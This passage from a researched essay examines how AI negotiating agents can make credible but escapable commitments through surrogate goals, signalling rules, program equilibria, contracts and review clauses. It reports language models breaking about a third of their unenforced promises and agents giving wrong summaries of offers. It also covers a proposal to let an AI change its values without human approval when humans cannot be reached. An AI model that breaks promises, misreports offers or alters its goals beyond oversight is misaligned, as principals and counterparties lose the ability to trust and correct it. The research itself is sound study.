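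Principals can correct such mistakes if they see each offer before it goes out. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested how much control people want and what it costs them. Their 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined. Each person played three games, with a different kind of help available in each:

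- An advisor proposed a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the advisor, the delegate and the coach, and players could always choose to act alone. When asked which they would use again, 44 percent of players chose the advisor, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while the rest wanted no help.

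Groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved 53.7 percent of the possible gain. Access to a delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10).

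Zhu and colleagues attribute the advisor's poor results to a "human filter". People who edited its proposals were more likely to shrink the trade than to enlarge it, and players with a coach usually ignored it. But people sent 71 percent of the advisor's proposals unchanged, and accepted trades that began with AI help were worth almost the same under the advisor (3.20) as under the delegate (3.29). The larger gap, which editing can't directly explain, was in trades that people proposed by themselves, which were worth 2.68 in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games. Perhaps the delegates' offers improved everyone's trading, or perhaps the better bargainers chose to play by hand when the only help available was a delegate.

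The time limit may also have made the advisor less helpful. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took more than 10 of them to answer. A purchasing manager with an afternoon to consider a supplier's offer might get much more out of an advisor than these players did.

Whatever the reason for the gap, the preference for keeping control seems strong. A firm whose managers insist on approving every offer will lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive, but it can stop the agent from conceding too early or losing a good contract over a small price difference.

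### Bargaining with no one to remember it

The agents in these studies had no public position to defend. In the house sale, the procurement game and the competition, each negotiation was also separate, so a reputation earned in one could not affect the next.

This affects what counts as good bargaining. Suppose the buyer purchases ten similar machines a year from the same seller. For the first, his agent calls 75 its final offer and the seller insists on 80. Paying 80 still gains the buyer 20, which would count as a success in any of these studies. But if the seller learns to wait out his "final" offers and gets an extra 5 on each of the other nine machines, the buyer pays 45 more in total. If refusing 80 would have prevented that, he would have done better to lose the first machine.

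A developer who tunes agents to do well in one-off negotiations may therefore teach them to abandon a final offer whenever the available deal is profitable. That policy is right for someone selling a used lamp to a stranger, but it could be expensive for a firm with regular suppliers or one whose board is watching. The agent's scores would not reflect that cost.

With small changes, the house sale could test whether agents can tell the difference. The buyer's principal could announce to his investors that he will pay no more than $228,000, while the seller refuses to go below $230,000. The mandate would state how much breaking the announcement would cost him. The house is worth $235,000 to him, so the agent should pay $230,000 if that cost is $1,000 and walk away if it is $10,000. Running the same negotiation without the announcement would show how often the agent walks away from $230,000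 anyway.

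## Commitments designed to leave a way out

A public ultimatum or a delegate that never yields can trap a principal in a conflict she didn't want. She might avoid this by committing to something other than how she will respond. She could commit to a way of signaling her resolve, redirect threats against her to a harmless target, promise to move only if the other side does, or set a date for reviewing her agent's mandate. Each of these leaves her some freedom to yield, but the other side has to be able to check what she has committed to.

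### A rule for signals instead of a vow to fight

A side that shows resolve by spending money has to spend enough that an unresolved side would not copy it. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) shows how a state can avoid most of this expense by choosing its signals before it knows how resolved it will be. In their model, a state holds a territory that a rival may try to take. The state first commits to a public rule linking its future resolve to a visible action, such as holding a small military exercise only if it would fight. It then learns how much it values the territory and does what the rule requires. The rival sees the action and decides whether to attack. If the rival attacks, the state can still fight or give up the territory.

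The figures below come from one of their examples, multiplied by 100. A resolved state values the territory at 300 and an unresolved one at 80. War lowers the state's payoff by 150 and gives it a 60 percent chance of winning the territory. Fighting is therefore worth 30 to a resolved state and −102 to an unresolved one, while giving up the territory is worth 0 to either. Two-thirds of possible rivals would leave a state alone if they were sure it would fight, and all of them would attack if they were sure it would yield. Suppose there is a three in four chance that the state turns out to be resolved.

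Without a rule, an unresolved state that passed for a resolved one would keep the territory two-thirds of the time, which is worth about 53 to it. A resolved state therefore has to spend 53 to set itself apart. With a rule, the two types only have to do visibly different things, so the cheapest visible action will do. Here it costs 10. Sawada and colleagues' formulas give these results:

| How the state shows its resolve | State's average payoff | Chance of war |
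|---|---|---|
| Spending money, with no rule | 118 | 25% |
| Spending money under a rule fixed in advance | 155 | 25% |
| Audience cost of at most 60 | 109 | 43% |
| Audience cost of 102 or more | 162 | 33% |

With an audience cost of 60, two-thirds of unresolved states still bluff, making a threat they would not carry out. Rivals know this, so more of them attack, and many find themselves facing a state that will fight. An audience cost of 102 or more makes even an unresolved state carry out its threat. This deters every rival that can be deterred, but the unresolved state then has to fight the rest.

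Sawada and colleagues prove that a large enough audience cost always leaves the state better off than a signalling rule does, because a state incurs the audience cost only if it backs down, whereas under the rule someone always bears the burden of signalling. But if Snyder and Borghard are right that real audience costs are usually small, the third row of the table is the fairer comparison. Raising the audience cost somewhat doesn't necessarily help either. Where every unresolved state bluffs, it only increases the loss from each failed bluff.

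Oddly, the rule in the second row has the unresolved state pay the 10. This costs only 2.5 on average, because a quarter of states are unresolved, whereas having the resolved state pay would cost 7.5. The rival knows the rule, so it can correctly read spending as a sign of weakness and doing nothing as a sign of resolve. In the model, spending has this reversed meaning whenever the state is more likely than not to be resolved.

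This rule could also fail, because an unresolved state that follows it loses 10 and then its territory. By doing nothing, the state would look resolved, save the 10 and keep the territory two-thirds of the time, a gain of about 63. Sawada and colleagues suggest preventing this with laws or automated algorithms. The American DEFCON system already links levels of threat to costly and visible military measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised against lowering it at once because the Russians would notice immediately. An algorithm could go further by assessing the state's resolve, choosing the matching action and carrying it out, for instance by using up ammunition where it would hurt nobody. It would decide only what to signal, unlike the launch system in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments.

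A rival would have to check both that the rule was in force and that the algorithm had honest information. The second check is much harder. Anyone can see whether an exercise took place, but a government's resolve is partly a private judgement, and officials who wanted to look firm could give the algorithm false figures. Sawada and colleagues leave for future work the case where a state can change its plan later or interfere with the algorithm, which is the most important case for a firm that can edit its agent's instructions in seconds.

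### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is meant to soften the conflict when both sides turn out to be unwilling to back down, which a signalling rule does not do. Tobias Baumann named the idea in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

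A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains the idea with two countries that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. By default, both commissions bring an army, and war breaks out if both demand the desert. Under a safe Pareto improvement, the countries instruct their commissions to leave the armies at home but to treat conflicting demands as though they had led to war. The first number in each cell is the first country's payoff.

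| | With armies | Score the commissions must use without armies | Real value without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first does | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second does | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither does | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Because their scores have not changed, the commissions should bargain exactly as before. If each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, the countries would have fought one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to agree on how likely war was, or on what a fair division would be, because no outcome gets worse for either of them.

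The armies and the scoring are fixed, but each commission can still demand or yield. Each country has to see the other's instructions and know that they bind, because a country that sent an army against an unarmed neighbour would gain 5 while the neighbour lost 5. Seeing the instructions may not be enough. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) points out that a country would need to see clearly how the other's representative makes decisions to know that it follows the altered scores.

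They propose a "token game" that is easier to check. The parties agree beforehand what each combination of choices will commit them to do, then write their choices on paper and reveal them together. Anyone can see afterwards whether they did what they agreed, so a court could enforce the agreement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the players pay each other. In one of its games, two players who both stand firm lose 9 each, and two who both yield get 3 each. Under the agreement, if both write down that they will stand firm, they draw lots. They have the conflict with a 5 in 12 chance and otherwise both yield, so each loses only 2 on average. Every other outcome improves or stays the same for each player, and the agreement adjusts the payoffs so that neither has a new reason to be tougher or softer.

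Players can still disagree about which improvement to adopt. The 2026 paper tested these schemes on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size. Allowing payments made improvements much more common and more valuable, but tended to make them harder to agree on, because a payment that helps one player comes from the other.

A second danger is that a principal who won't be harmed by a clash may tell her agent to demand more than she otherwise would. A counterparty who foresees this has a reason not to join the scheme. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, considers a safeguard that requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. Even that may not be enough, because an agent might demand 60 percent of a disputed resource from everybody when it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known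 from the start that the other side would refuse to join.

### Teaching the goal to a language model

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to build agents like Bob's. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the other version, it says it will burn its own money. An agent with a surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often. The researchers compared four methods:

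- Prompting: the instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: further training teaches the model to answer a surrogate threat as it would answer the matching ordinary threat.
- Three steps: the model checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary one, and finally answers the rewritten version in a fresh session with no record of the original.
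- Three steps with a specialist: a fine-tuned model does the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the two responses most closely, the three-step method was nearly as close, and prompting did much worse. The fresh session probably explains much of the three-step method's success, because a model may give in less often when the session already shows that the threat is harmless.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The researchers checked whether agents had started trying to stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat. With the three-step method, the agents' behaviour changed by at most 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 percent for fine-tuned models and over 10 percent for models that had only the prompt and did not write out their reasoning.

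These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to correct both problems. More importantly, nobody in the experiment had to choose which threat to make, so the experiment does not show that a real Alice would switch from adverts to burning money.

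Alice has no reason to switch from threatening to run the adverts to threatening to burn her money if Bob's agent treats the two threats identically. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the adverts, but if she never notices the surrogate goal, he has only changed how his agent responds to ordinary threats. Alice also has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. Bob doesn't care whether she burns her money, so if he can overrule his agent, he will refuse every surrogate threat, and Alice will go back to the adverts. A surrogate goal therefore makes conflict less harmful only if Bob gives up some control over his agent.

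### Promises that bind only if both sides make them

The buyer of the machine has offered 75 and the seller has asked for 85. Both may be willing to settle at 80 but reluctant to move first, because whoever moves alone looks weak and may have to move again. A conditional commitment can solve this, because each side promises to move only if the other does.

Moshe Tennenholtz formalized the idea in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Both can submit the instruction "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise don't". Neither can gain by submitting anything else, because the other program would then not cooperate and the player who changed would get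 at most 2. Each player can therefore believe the other's promise to cooperate, without being bound to cooperate if the other submits a different program.

The simplest check requires the two programs to be identical, which is too strict because an extra space in one would end the cooperation. A program could instead try to predict what the other will do, but no method can do this reliably for every possible program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to read the other side's code approximately. This lets differently written programs cooperate, but the models can misread code, and a hostile counterparty could write code to exploit those mistakes.

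Programs can also rescue a negotiation after both sides have made incompatible demands, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls renegotiation. The programs first work out what each would have done by default. If the outcome would have been bad for both sides, they replace it with a better one. Both sides must have built in this step in advance, so a firm that rushes out a crude, unchangeable agent to commit first may lose the option.

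*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for agents to commit without reading each other's code. In each round, every agent proposes what it will do. Each then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them commit, the plan is binding; otherwise each agent acts as it likes.

The agents in these experiments learned by trial and error and were not language models. In a game like the one above, they learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. When the other agent proposed to cheat, they declined the plan and protected themselves. In another game, one player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, and otherwise both got nothing. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns gaining the 2, which gives each an average of 0.5 a round. In a game about contributing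 to a shared fund, groups of up to ten agents accepted the joint plan more than 99 percent of the time.

The game carried out every plan the agents accepted, but the buyer and seller would need a court, or someone trusted to hold the money, to enforce theirs. Their proposals also reveal information even if the plan fails. If the buyer proposes 80 and the seller declines, he can return to 75, but she knows that 75 was not final. A sealed program that compared the two proposals and then deleted them would reduce this problem.

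### What language models do with contracts

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether language models can write useful commitments for themselves. Two copies of a model each had to cross a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. Neither started with both of the main colours, so they often had to help each other. They could promise to provide the chips for some of each other's moves, but nothing enforced these promises. On average, the six models broke 32 percent of the promises when they came due. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the small model Qwen-3-30B.

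The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, software turned the deal into code that paid for particular squares automatically. In another, the deal stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model read the negotiation on every turn to decide whether the deal covered the move. The players still chose their own routes and could make further promises.

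The coded contracts raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with a coded one and 46 percent with one in ordinary language. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, and neither kind usually covered enough to finish the game. But players with ordinary-language contracts made half as many further deals, often because they thought the contract already covered everything they needed. A partial commitment can therefore backfire if an agent thinks it is complete.

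On boards where only one player needed help, the coded contract raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. A principal in a strong position might want more than that from her agent. The study paired copies of the same model and ran most boards only once, so other pairings could behave differently.

It also gave the players no legitimate way to leave. A player who could not make a payment under a coded contract immediately scored zero, and Wyse and colleagues leave renegotiation for future work. In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed a gentler alternative, in which a party can withdraw by paying a penalty. Suppose the buyer agrees to pay 80 for the machine or 20 to leave the deal. He will leave only if he can find the same machine for less than 60. If the seller turned down 60 from a dealer to wait for him and can now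 get only 40, the penalty brings her total back to 60. The parties can choose the size of the penalty, which they can't do with an audience cost. It has to be high enough to discourage the buyer from bluffing but low enough that he can still afford to leave.

### Mandates that come up for review

Many firms will find it easier to write an exit into the agent's mandate, such as a review date, an expiry date, or a duty to consult the principal before a final refusal. Researchers do not seem to have tested these clauses on AI agents, so the case for them depends on how a sensible counterparty would respond.

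Suppose a seller gives her agent a price floor of 85, which the buyer can verify, and will review it in four days. The buyer gains 15 if he pays 85 now. Each day without the machine costs him 1. If the seller lowers the floor to 70 at the review, he gains 30, minus the 4 he lost by waiting. He should wait if he thinks the chance of this is above 4 in 15, or about 27 percent. The floor is as firm as any other commitment until the review, but a buyer who fully believes it may still choose not to buy before then.

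The incentive to wait also reinforces itself. Buyers who need the machine urgently will pay 85 before the review, so those who remain will mostly be patient or unable to afford that price. That gives the seller a reason to lower her floor, which the patient buyers can foresee.

The seller could make waiting less attractive by leaving the date of the price review to chance. If there is a 5 percent chance each day of a review that lowers the floor to 70, waiting another day gains the buyer 0.75 on average and costs him 1, so he should buy now. This works only if he is sure that she can't call a review as soon as he refuses. Events could also trigger the review, such as a change in the dealer's offer or a new service record for the machine. The buyer then gains nothing by waiting unless he expects good news, and the seller has an explanation if she has to lower a price she called final.

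An expiry date suits a threat because the principal can let the threat lapse instead of withdrawing it. Suppose a buyer's agent suspends orders from a supplier until the supplier agrees to a price cut that would cost it 30. The suspension costs the supplier 4 a day. If the suspension lapses after five days, the supplier loses only 20 by waiting, so the threat fails. If it lasts ten days, the supplier would lose 40 and should give in at once. But a supplier that has already held out for three days has only 28 left to lose, so it will wait for the suspension to end.

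The wording also affects how the buyer's own audience judges him. If he announces a ten-day suspension, he can resume orders when it ends and still have done what he said, but if he announces a suspension until the price falls, he is plainly backing down if he resumes them before it does. The expiry date protects him in this way only if he gives up some pressure on the supplier. If he can easily renew the suspension, the supplier has to guess whether he will and learns little from the date.

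A duty to consult the principal before a final refusal keeps an agent from losing a good deal by taking its mandate too literally, but it also makes the agent's refusals less believable. In the earlier example, where the agent asks 95 for an item worth 100 to the buyer, the buyer gains by refusing if he has more than a one in four chance of paying 80 instead. With a duty to consult, his refusal forces the agent to ask the seller. A clause that requires the seller's consent before *accepting* an offer works more like Putnam's ratification, and gives the buyer a reason to offer more.

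The other side has better reason to believe a refusal that the principal has personally confirmed than one that comes from the agent alone. But the principal should see the other side's actual offer, not just the agent's summary, which may be wrong, as it sometimes was in the experiments by Pan and colleagues.

The mandate also has to cover what happens when she can't be reached. In an extreme example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, developers forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The group suggests a narrow exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot check in with humans. A sleeping principal poses a smaller version of the same problem. If her silence counts as a refusal, the agent is as stuck as the representative of Schelling's absent board.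 If it counts as consent to a lower price, the other side will learn to make its final offer while she is asleep. Keeping the current offer open until she wakes is safer, provided the other side can wait.
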